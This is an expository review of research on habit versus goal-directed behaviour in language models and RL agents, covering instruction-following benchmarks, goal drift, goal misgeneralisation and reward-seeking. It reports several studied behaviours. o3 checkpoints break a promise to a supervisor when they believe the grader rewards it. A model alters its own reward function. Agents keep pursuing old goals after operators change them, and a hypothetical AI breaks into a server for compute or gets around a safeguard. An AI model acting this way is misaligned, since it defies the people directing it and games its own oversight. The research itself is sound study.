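Users sometimes want a model to break the conventions it learned in training. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 such tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. A model might have to write code without comments, give ten pieces of advice without using a list or paragraph breaks, or answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right. In some tasks, the instructions change partway through. In one, the user asks how gold is formed, withdraws the question, does the same with several others, and finally asks only how many sides a triangle has.

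Other language models scored the answers and agreed with human experts 98 per cent of the time. The table gives some of the scores out of 100, with those for the English tasks in the last two columns.

| Model | All tasks, English | All tasks, Chinese | Instructions that change | Deliberate mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | 75.7 | 76.5 | 84.6 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 73.7 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 75.3 |
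| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6 | 74.5 | 79.6 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 67.2 | 73.8 | 61.1 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 54.2 | 70.6 | 64.8 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, version without reasoning | 40.3 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 21.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

Models that reasoned before answering generally did better. The Qwen model without reasoning came fifth on IFEval, an older test with ordinary instructions, but fifteenth on this one, so a general weakness at following instructions doesn't explain its low rank here. In one example, a prompt included an instruction to summarise a passage, then cancelled it and set a different task, but Claude Opus 4 still wrote the summary.

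The researchers blame supervised fine-tuning, because the people who write the example answers are supposed to make them correct and well organised. This is plausible, but *Inverse IFEval* does not compare the same models before and after fine-tuning, and developers commonly use reinforcement learning as well. Some of the failures also look like slips. Claude Opus 4 made spelling mistakes on request, but put four in a sentence that should have had three. When the researchers took the best of 32 attempts at each task, four of the five models tested scored close to 90 or higher. These models could therefore produce the right answer to most tasks, but did not do so reliably.

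More recent coding agents still have this problem, though to a modest degree. *Harness-IF* (Huang et al., 2026) tested 12 of them on 60 tasks. According to *ReFormBench* (2026), the method includes leaving rules out of the instructions to see what the agents do by default. All 12 agents were worse at following rules that opposed these defaults, scoring 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on them than they did overall.

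### Familiar solutions to altered problems

Reasoning does not always help a model depart from what it has learned. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed a condition in well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and produced the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the well-known version.

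A model could also fail because it had misread the problem. To allow for this, the researchers had another language model check whether the first part of each solution accounted for the changed condition, and calculated accuracy only for attempts that passed. The table shows the results for 80 altered puzzles and 34 altered problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. The first four rows compare one model with its reasoning switched off and on, and the last two compare separately trained models.

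| Models | AIME problems, without long reasoning | AIME problems, with it | Puzzles, without long reasoning | Puzzles, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 33% | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 24% | 74% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 50% | 70% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 57% | 80% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 59% | 49% | 41% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 55% | 49% | 66% | 52% |

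Reasoning lowered accuracy in every row, although some of the differences are tiny. This contrasts with *Inverse IFEval*, possibly because reasoning lets a model check its answer against an unusual instruction, but also gives it more chances to drift into a famous solution when a problem resembles a famous one. In solutions that ended in a wrong answer, the later steps increasingly resembled the solution to the original problem. When the researchers cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short on the AIME problems, its accuracy rose from 33 to 54 per cent on the altered versions but fell from 75 to 31 per cent on the originals.

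Jang and colleagues describe this rigidity as a limitation of models trained by reinforcement learning, but say they have not identified which part of the training causes it. Their comparison gives only weak evidence that reinforcement learning is the cause. The largest drops are in the Qwen3 models, which use the same weights with reasoning on or off, so the immediate cause must be the long reasoning itself, although reinforcement learning may have shaped how the models reason. In the two pairs of separately trained models, accuracy on the AIME problems fell by 10 and 6 points, with a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points on each figure.

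Language models can also give a familiar diagnosis despite evidence against it. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) tested models on 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions that differed only in the symptoms that decided between two diseases. When GPT-5 diagnosed the first patient in a pair correctly, it gave the second the same, incorrect diagnosis 52 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 completely ignored the deciding symptoms in more than a third of its errors. But the cases were hard, and the three models diagnosed only 42 to 54 per cent of the first patients correctly, so limited medical knowledge may explain some of the errors on the second.

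### What reinforcement learning does to an old response

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers need to compare the same model before and after it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) did this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small language models they trained from scratch on nine million text games. In a typical game, the model has to open a locked chest to leave a room, and can use a key or a hammer. Normally, the key works 80 per cent of the time and the hammer never works. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does.

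If the lock has changed in 5 per cent of games, the probability that it has changed after k failures with the key is:

π(k) = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

This gives 21 per cent after one failure and 57 per cent after two. On the next try, the key will work with probability 0.8(1 − π) and the hammer with probability π. If the model has only one try left, the hammer is therefore the better choice once π exceeds about 0.44, which happens after the second failure.

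The games in the training data came from a simulated player that switched to the hammer with probability π(k), and the models learned to do almost the same. When choosing between the two tools, they gave the hammer a probability of 22 per cent after one failure and 56 per cent after two. Reinforcement learning changed these figures to 10 and 77 per cent. The models now switched less often when it was too early and more often when it was time, rather than favouring the key overall, even though most of the rewards had come from using it.

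The result was different when the training data hardly ever showed a player switching in time. When the player used the hammer after two failures in at most one case in 232, none of 90 training runs taught the model to switch. Instead, reinforcement learning reduced the small probability that the model had initially given the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

The researchers used a form of GRPO, so the model could learn to switch from a group of attempts only if at least one of them switched and won. A run had an even chance of learning the switch when the expected number of such groups was about 35. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that the shorter runs had missed. More reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen an old response or replace it, depending on how often the model tries the alternative and succeeds.

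Most of these models had only 10.7 million parameters, far fewer than the models people use. Their goal also never changed, since they always had to leave the room. The action that worked changed, as in a contingency test, but the value of the outcome did not.

### Old actions after a new task

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) changed the goals of agents in simulated environments for household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. They fine-tuned seven models on records of successful attempts. They then took a moment from such a record, kept the rest of the context the same, and replaced the task with one for which the recorded next action was wrong. For example, if the page showed a product in several colours and the agent had originally chosen blue, the new task might be to buy the red one.

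The table shows how often four of the models still took the old action after 20 or 800 training updates.

| Model | Household tasks, 20 updates | Household tasks, 800 updates | Shopping, 20 updates | Shopping, 800 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6.6% | 21.1% | 10.3% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.1% | 42.9% | 3.4% | 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 55.0% | 1.9% | 22.9% |

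The old action became more common between 20 and 800 updates in 20 of the 21 combinations of seven models and three environments. The exception was Qwen3-4B in the shopping task. This looks like the effect of extended training that Adams found in rats. However, part of the increase could come from models learning to produce more readable responses, because the researchers counted unreadable responses as not repeating the old action.

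As training went on, the models also put less attention weight on the task description when producing a response. The rest of the context often made the next action in the training examples predictable, so a model could imitate the examples well without using the task description. Teaching a model to restate its task did not solve the problem. After 800 updates on examples that restated the task, Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

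This training was mostly imitation, not reinforcement learning. Each example makes the recorded action more likely, by an amount that depends on how far the model was from predicting it. The update needs no reward and has much the same form as the action prediction error in Miller and colleagues' theory of habits. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, and it too repeated the old action more often by the end of training, but this result comes from a single small model.

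In another test, the researchers replaced the task given to GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, with "xxxx" and told the model that it could ask a question instead of acting. In the household environment, it still acted in 81 per cent of its responses. It acted in 99.7 per cent when its recent actions suggested an obvious next step, such as opening a safe after carrying a phone to it, and in 29 per cent when no next step was obvious.

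When a model cannot read its task, taking a harmless next step may be reasonable, and it is different from ignoring a known goal. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 95 per cent of the household tasks when given a full description. Liu and colleagues did not give it the replacement tasks, so their results do not show how often it would repeat an old action after receiving a new goal.

### Goals that persist in the context

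An agent that works on a long task builds up a record of its own actions, and this record can lead it to depart from its instructions. Goal drift is an agent's departure from its assigned goal over a long task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied it in language models that managed a fictional investment fund. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, gave the agent one of two incompatible goals, either maximising profit or minimising emissions.

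In one experiment, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to make the goal minimising emissions, and the same model continued for ten more steps. Roughly, they counted it as having switched if it put more than 80 per cent of the fund into low-emission stocks over those ten steps. Throughout, the agent also received news and messages that urged it to act against its current goal.

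| Model | Did it adopt the new goal? |
|---|---|
| GPT models | Yes, reliably and at once |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without reasoning | Yes, reliably and at once |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | No, it consistently kept pursuing profit |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | No, it consistently kept pursuing profit |

Reasoning made a large difference to Claude, but Gemini switched goals without it. The models that failed may not have noticed the change, because the researchers edited the original prompt instead of announcing the new goal in a new message. The models may also have taken the record of 15 profitable steps as better evidence of what people wanted than the edited prompt. And once the goal was to minimise emissions, the messages began to include arguments for profit, which pushed the models towards the old goal alongside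 their past actions.

A second experiment tested the influence of the record more directly. When the newer models started from the beginning with the goal of making a profit, they kept to it under pressure for 30 steps, while GPT-4o-mini, an older model, did not. The researchers then had the newer models take over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued to drift. Models with reasoning did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. With a vaguer system prompt, even GPT-5-mini had difficulty, so some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions.

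Longer records seemed to have more influence. In another version, the system prompt told the agent to minimise emissions at first and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the first phase and the ten steps after the switch before a newer model took over. When the first phase lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning recovered completely within ten steps. When it lasted 32, only GPT-5.1 consistently did. The other models tended to spend new money on profitable stocks but keep the environmental stocks they had inherited. Most models recovered better in a simulated emergency room, where they only had to put patients in order, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

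This resembles learning by repetition, because each purchase adds another example to the context, and a language model tends to continue patterns in its text. But it is not reinforcement learning, because no reward changes the model's weights, which stay fixed throughout. A model that takes over from GPT-4o-mini is even repeating GPT-4o-mini's actions rather than its own. The weights still determine how readily a model follows the pattern, which may be why the model families behave so differently.

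Starting a new conversation would remove the record of the earlier one but not the stocks the agent had already bought. Researchers could test the effect of the record separately by giving a model the stocks and the goal without the earlier conversation. If the model then sold the stocks that no longer served the goal, the record must have kept the agent from selling them.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small agents that repeat a call to a software tool just after seeing it fail. Telling them in plain language not to repeat the call did not solve the problem.

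### A devaluation test for language models

None of these experiments teaches a language model to earn a particular outcome and then makes that outcome worthless. Schulz and Scheuber propose one that would. They designed it to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour, weak goal-directed control and excessively strong habits, which are difficult to tell apart in people. It has five parts:

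1. Researchers reward a language model agent for giving certain responses to certain cues. They train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer.
2. They make one of the outcomes worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent.
3. They present the cues again without any feedback.
4. They check whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome.
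5. They silence the pathway in the network that links a cue directly to a response, and repeat the test.

If the agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the two explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of outcomes | Effect of silencing the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Insensitive after brief or long training | Poor | Agent stays insensitive |
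| Strong habit | Insensitive only after long training | Intact | Agent becomes sensitive again |

The last column corresponds to Coutureau and Killcross's experiment on the infralimbic cortex of overtrained rats.

The two ways of devaluing the outcome would test different things. An agent that reads that the outcome is worthless has to use information in its context to override a tendency in its weights. Training with the reward set to zero would change the weights instead. To match the rat experiments, the agent would have to encounter the worthless outcome without giving the trained response, because otherwise the training could weaken the response directly.

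Unlike a rat, a language model has been trained on text about habits, so it might behave like an overtrained animal because that text describes how such animals behave. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore give a written account of the reward training to a copy of the model that had not received it. If the copy behaved like the trained model, the researchers could not conclude that the rewards had created a habit. They would first have to confirm that the copy could use such an account, because a small model might not be able to. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies that used a model trained on text had ruled out the possibility that the behavior came from descriptions in that text.

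Silencing the pathway avoids the problem because the agent reads the same text before and after, but it is also the hardest part to carry out. Researchers would have to find separate parts of the network for habitual and goal-directed control, and in current models these functions may be too entangled to separate. They would also need to check that silencing the pathway had not simply damaged the model.

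Even a clear result in favour of habit would not show how the habit formed. Schulz and Scheuber set aside the theory that habits come from repetition without reward, because it makes the same predictions as the strong-habit explanation in this experiment. To help distinguish the two, researchers could train a third copy to imitate the same responses equally often without rewarding it. If that copy became just as insensitive, repetition would be enough to explain the habit.

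It remains untested whether rewarding a language model for the same action over a longer period makes the action less sensitive to the value of its outcome. Schulz and Scheuber have not run this experiment. Liu and colleagues found that longer training made old actions more persistent, but they relied mainly on imitation and changed the task instead of the value of an outcome.

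## Whether a persisting action reflects a habit or a goal

An agent that carries on as before after its goal has changed does not necessarily have a habit. Suppose a delivery robot has always taken parcels to the post room by turning left at a junction, and its operator now tells it to take them to the storeroom on the right. Three robots could all turn left, for different reasons:

- The first never consults the new goal. Its policy responds to the junction and ignores the instruction.
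- The second knows the new goal and has worked out that it should turn right, but its trained response takes control.
- The third still pursues the old goal. It turns left because that gets the parcel to the post room.

The first two robots are acting out of habit. The third is goal-directed, but its goal is no longer the one its operator has set.

The second robot resembles a person with weak willpower. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander suggests that training might give an AI useful reflexes first and a planning module later. The planner would at first be worse than the reflexes at most things, so the AI would learn to rely on the reflexes, and might still do so in some situations after the planner had become better. This is speculation, but an agent that followed Keramati and colleagues' arbitration rule could fail in the same way.

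The difference matters for safety because the robots react differently when somebody tries to stop them. If the operator locks the left corridor, the first robot is stuck, the second may turn round and head for the storeroom, and the third looks for another way into the post room. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent can only cause accidents. A habit can still be dangerous if the action does harm. Better planning would help the second robot correct itself but make the third more effective at doing the wrong thing.

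### Three tests

The left turn alone does not show which robot is acting from habit and which is pursuing a goal. An experimenter could ask each robot for its current goal, give it more time before it acts, or block the left turn and open a route to the post room that it has never used.

| Robot | Asked for its current goal | Given more time | Left turn blocked, new route to the post room |
|---|---|---|---|
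| Never consults the new goal | Cannot say, or gives the old one | Turns left | Stops, or keeps trying to turn left |
| Knows the new goal but is overridden | Gives the new one | Turns right | Goes to the storeroom |
| Still pursues the old goal | May give either | Turns left | Takes the new route |

Asking the robot about its task is the weakest test, because a correct answer shows that it has the information but not that the information affects what it does. Qwen3-8B, for example, correctly restated its task and then put the phone in a drawer. The third robot may also know what its operator wants but be working towards something else, so it helps to consider what an agent values as well as what somebody has told it to do. Some of the people who seemed to act out of habit in the study by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues may have been like the third robot, because they still liked the outcome.

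Allowing more time to respond can identify the second robot, just as Hardwick's well-practised volunteers followed the new rule when they had longer to prepare. It doesn't distinguish the first robot from the third. Extra time can also introduce new errors, since some language models returned to a familiar solution when they reasoned for longer.

The last test separates the third robot from the other two, because only an agent that pursues the old outcome has a reason to take an unfamiliar route to it. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who walks to work by habit and finds the usual path blocked. The barrier makes the professor think about the goal and, still wanting to get there, choose another way into the building. But in the robot test, nobody wants the parcel in the post room any more, so a robot that stops to think about its current goal should go to the storeroom.

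Psychologists disagree about how many human habits would count as habits under such a test. Wood and colleagues hold that familiar surroundings trigger habits directly, but they quote other researchers who think all human actions serve goals. A commentary, *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, argues that Wood and colleagues dismissed goal-directed explanations too easily.

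Tolman's plus-shaped maze is a version of the new-route test, because a rat starting from the opposite arm has to make an unpractised turn to reach the old food location. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, reports that most rats go to the old food location after limited training, while most repeat their old turn after extended training. The pattern is less consistent when rats have to swim to a hidden platform, where some studies found no early preference and others found a shift in the opposite direction.

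An early form of the maze test also shows how behavior that looks goal-directed can be a response to a cue. Blodgett and a colleague placed a single reflective disc outside the maze and later moved it to the other side of the room. A rat that followed the disc might have known where the food was in relation to it, or might have learned to run towards the disc. Later experimenters put several objects around the maze and changed the rat's starting point instead of moving the objects.

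The experimenter also has to check that the agent is able to use the new route. One way is to give an identical robot the old instruction and block its left turn too. If that robot doesn't take the new route either, the first robot's failure to take it provides little evidence about its goals.

An agent can fail to take the route without having a habit. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, note that researchers have tests that confirm goal-directed control but no established equivalent for habit. Turner and Balleine trained rats to respond differently to two signals, with both responses earning the same food. After devaluation, the rats still gave the trained response to each signal, which general confusion would not explain. A similar test for the robot would train it to make a different turn at each of two junctions, with both turns leading to the post room.

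### Learning the wrong goal

An agent can pursue the wrong goal even if nobody has changed the intended one. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent trains with a correct reward and remains competent in a new situation, but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal.

Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going to the coin and going to the end were equally good strategies. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

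An agent that isn't seeking the coin can still collect many coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidental successes by calculating how often an agent would run into an invisible coin.

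More varied training reduced the problem. When 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough. But in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, it kept relying on the cheese's usual position in the top right corner until the researchers varied that position over quite a large area.

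Habit and goal misgeneralisation differ in what the agent has learned. A rat with a habit may know exactly what the lever produces, and may once have pressed it for that reason, but its pressing no longer depends on the outcome. An agent with a misgeneralised goal adjusts its actions to reach an outcome, but that outcome is wrong and may have been from the start. The third robot differs from both because its goal was correct until the operator changed it.

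It is less clear which description fits the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues trained it with PPO, which uses an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest values to places next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been aiming for what the critic valued, it should have stopped at the wall. Instead, it went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

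The actor may therefore have learned something closer to "keep moving right" than to "reach the end". This could be a habit, supported by skilled responses to obstacles. Testing the agent on a level where it must first go left to reach the end would help to settle the question. The maze agent's behaviour is better evidence of a goal. It reached the top right corner of different mazes, so it could not have been repeating one memorised series of turns.

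Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition, which compares two explanations of the agent's path. One assumes that the agent pursues some goal, and the other that it follows a fixed policy with no goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R)η(R)

p_fixed(τ) = Σ p(τ | d)ν(d)

Here τ is the path, R is a possible goal expressed as a reward function, and d is a possible fixed policy. The terms η(R) and ν(d) are the probabilities the researchers give each goal and policy before seeing the path. The agent has a misgeneralised goal if p_agent is higher on average in the new situation and the agent earns little of the intended reward.

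In a small grid world, the researchers calculated a probability of at least 0.9999 that a policy was pursuing a goal when it kept going to the old goal location from new starting points. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one path and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. It also uses only the path, so a table that listed the right move for every square would get the same probability as a planner that took the same path.

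*Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes a criterion that could distinguish a habit from a goal. It counts a system as an agent if the system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If the effects of "left" and "right" were swapped, the planner could change its moves once it knew about the swap, while the table would stay the same. A practical way to make such a change is to block one corridor and open another.

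### Whether reward becomes the goal

An agent might also come to pursue the reward signal itself. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, argued against expecting this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting reward.

Suppose a trainer uses a policy-gradient method to train a robot, pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward changes the robot's weights so that similar actions become more likely in similar situations. Because the robot's network was processing information about rubbish and bins when it earned those rewards, training strengthens computations that recognise rubbish, pick it up and put it away. This can happen without the robot representing the reward.

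The robot may later learn what the button does. But it has never earned a reward by thinking about the button, so training has given it no particular tendency to press it. If the robot cares about putting rubbish away, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but TurnTrout argues that these agents need not care only about reward. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet did not produce animals that care only about doing so. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes with it. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as strongly as agents that seek reward.

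This argument doesn't settle whether a persisting action is a habit or serves a goal. The computations that reward strengthens could be a simple link between seeing rubbish and grabbing it, or a planner that works out how to get rubbish into a bin. Either kind of agent could keep grabbing rubbish after learning that the reward had changed, whereas a reward optimiser would change its behaviour as soon as it knew.

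The strongest reply is that some agents understand reward before reinforcement learning begins. In the 2022 essay, TurnTrout assumed that an agent would have no thoughts about reward early in training, so training could not strengthen them. TurnTrout has since added that this reasoning does not hold for language models, which have already read about reward. If a model sometimes considers what will earn a reward and then succeeds, training can strengthen that way of thinking.

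Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found evidence of this in checkpoints of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward. They trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described the grader's preference as a fact. They did not simply state the preference in a prompt because the model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test.

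If the researchers had changed only the grader's preference, a model might have inferred that users want whatever the grader rewards, and then done it for the users' sake. They therefore trained two copies on opposite stories. In one, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

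| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This resembles a devaluation test because it changes what the model believes an action's result is worth without letting it experience the change. The late checkpoint adjusted strongly, so its promise-breaking was not a habit. Extended training made rats less sensitive to an outcome's worth, but this model became more sensitive to what it thought would earn a reward.

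The same pattern appeared on average across 14 coding tests, where the documents described preferences such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Its strength varied between tests, and all the evidence about changes during training comes from one run. As a side effect of the documents, both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than before, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty.

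The promise experiment does not show that the model valued reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if beliefs about its grader guide its behaviour, even if it seeks approval only to protect some other goal. In a later post, TurnTrout sets a stricter standard, under which a model trained with standard reinforcement learning would have to choose reward over task completion more than 70 per cent of the time in varied tasks, and try to influence the reward signal itself. Breaking a promise to complete a task does not meet that standard. TurnTrout cites an experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, and still expects ordinary training not to produce a reward optimiser, but considers one more likely than in 2022.

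### Planning without a world model

Sutton and Barto's textbook compares model-based reinforcement learning to goal-directed behaviour and model-free learning to habit. In *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, Adam Shimi asks whether safety researchers also mean "model-based" when they call an AI goal-directed. One example compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. The first works out the best move from the rules, and the second looks it up in a giant table. They play identically, but only the first seems to be pursuing a win. If the rules changed so that three in a row lost the game, the first could work out different moves from the new rules, while the second would need a new table.

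Rohin Shah, whose writing on goal-directed AI had prompted the question, replied that model-based agents are usually goal-directed but that powerful model-free agents often are too, giving the example of AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. He sees a smooth spectrum between habitual and goal-directed thinking. He agreed with Shimi that an agent would be less goal-directed if it had a model but failed to update it when the world changed. He also said that other researchers see something closer to a threshold and think that an intelligent agent must carry out some kind of search.

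Shah's example of an agent in the middle of the spectrum solves mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall. This works in any maze without detached walls, including ones the agent has never seen, even though it has no map and does not represent the exit. Such an agent could get around a blocked corridor and reach the old outcome without pursuing it. A good new-route test therefore needs a route that no such simple rule would find.

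Researchers can also examine an agent's internal computations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so looking ahead helps. The agent's designers gave it no world model, but its network could perform three rounds of computation before each move.

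The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there later, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones that used only the board as input, so the network must have contained information about the agent's future moves.

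Together, the predictions for all the squares formed a plan. The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that would not work. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate. Extra waiting time began to help it solve more puzzles at about the stage of training when the probes could reliably detect its plans.

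A probe could still detect information that the agent never uses, so the researchers changed the plans to rule this out. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route when the researchers altered each of the network's three layers.

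| Route and pattern added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, from the trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, from the trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results with random patterns varied widely, but the trained patterns worked more often in every layer. These trained patterns specified only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. The results are good evidence that the agent's plans helped control its moves. The evidence that the agent compares plans by their consequences is weaker, because it consists mostly of individual examples. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another game and another type of network, but left open whether model-free agents generally learn to plan.

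An agent's training method therefore does not determine how it chooses its actions. The Sokoban agent learned to plan through model-free training, while several agents with learned world models kept heading for a reward that had shrunk. Planning also does not make an agent respond to a new goal. The Sokoban agent always had to get boxes onto targets, and it might plan just as well for that outcome after someone wanted the boxes elsewhere.

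Researchers have begun to combine behavioural tests with probes in language models too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model that had to reach a goal in a grid world. Probes of the model's internal activity found a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. The paper notes that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to an agent.

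### Advanced agents as collections of habits

An agent might plan in some situations and rely on stored responses in others. In the dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, two people debate whether a highly capable AI could work like this. One of them, Matt, suggests it could combine many "cognitive habits", learned ways of thinking that apply in particular contexts. A cognitive habit could be a way of planning, so the term doesn't mean habits in the sense of actions performed regardless of their outcomes.

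Their main example is an AI that can carry out a six-month research project and runs short of computing power. It might know how to break into a server to get more but never consider it, because it had not learned to use that strategy. Matt argues that broad knowledge and broad planning are separate abilities. An AI could choose chess moves by searching ahead but choose jokes by repeating ones it has heard. It could also become more capable by storing more useful responses, without searching more.

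The other participant replies that stored plans are least useful when an agent meets an obstacle it has never seen, and original research is full of such obstacles. An AI that can do research must have learned general ways to notice what it lacks and get it, and these should apply to computing power as well as to information. The participant expects at least ten parts of a novel project to differ more from the AI's training than the plan to get more computing power would. Matt had no immediate answer, but later argued that how far such skills transfer depends on how the system stores and retrieves knowledge. For example, a language model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son when given her name.

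They also disagree about whether such limits would last. An AI might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas and deliberately look for more of them. A limit that came only from habit could then disappear, while one that was part of the AI's goals would be more likely to survive. Matt thinks that training could build in preferences for some strategies without making them goals, and that these preferences could still strongly affect what the AI does.

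The dialogue is unfinished and reports no experiments designed to settle the dispute. Højmark and colleagues' approach is compatible with Matt's view because they treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one kind of task but not another. Current language models' failures on altered puzzles also suggest that familiar contexts can trigger familiar solutions. But neither the approach nor these failures show how an AI would behave if it could do months of original research.

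If Matt is right, an agent that passes a safety test in one context may still pursue an old goal in another. If the other participant is right, an agent that has never tried to get around a safeguard may do so the first time the safeguard stops it from finishing its work. Either way, developers would learn more by repeating the new-route test in several contexts, with obstacles unlike those in training, than by watching the agent repeat its usual action.

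## Designing agents that respond when their goals change

An office agent has emailed the same sales report to the same managers every working day for two years. Its developer has kept training it by rewarding successful deliveries. One morning, the head of sales tells the agent to stop because the report now includes salaries that most of the managers should not see.

The agent might send the report anyway for several reasons. It may never have learned to take account of such an instruction. It may have learned that the report is unwanted without updating the other values that depend on this. It may send the report out of habit before working out what the instruction implies. Or stopping may have been right so rarely in training that the agent never learned to do it. These failures need different remedies, all of which have drawbacks.

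### Giving the policy its goal as an input

A goal-conditioned policy takes its goal as an input. It is written π(a | s, g) instead of π(a | s), where g is the goal.

*Adaptive World Models* (Gospodinov, Shaj and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of Dreamer on simulated figures whose objective kept changing, either to a new running speed or to a new skill such as standing or flipping. Ordinary Dreamer failed with every kind of change. The second version mostly adapted. It inferred its task from recent observations, actions and rewards, and passed the result to its model and policy. The researchers gave the third version the task directly, to show the best that inference could achieve.

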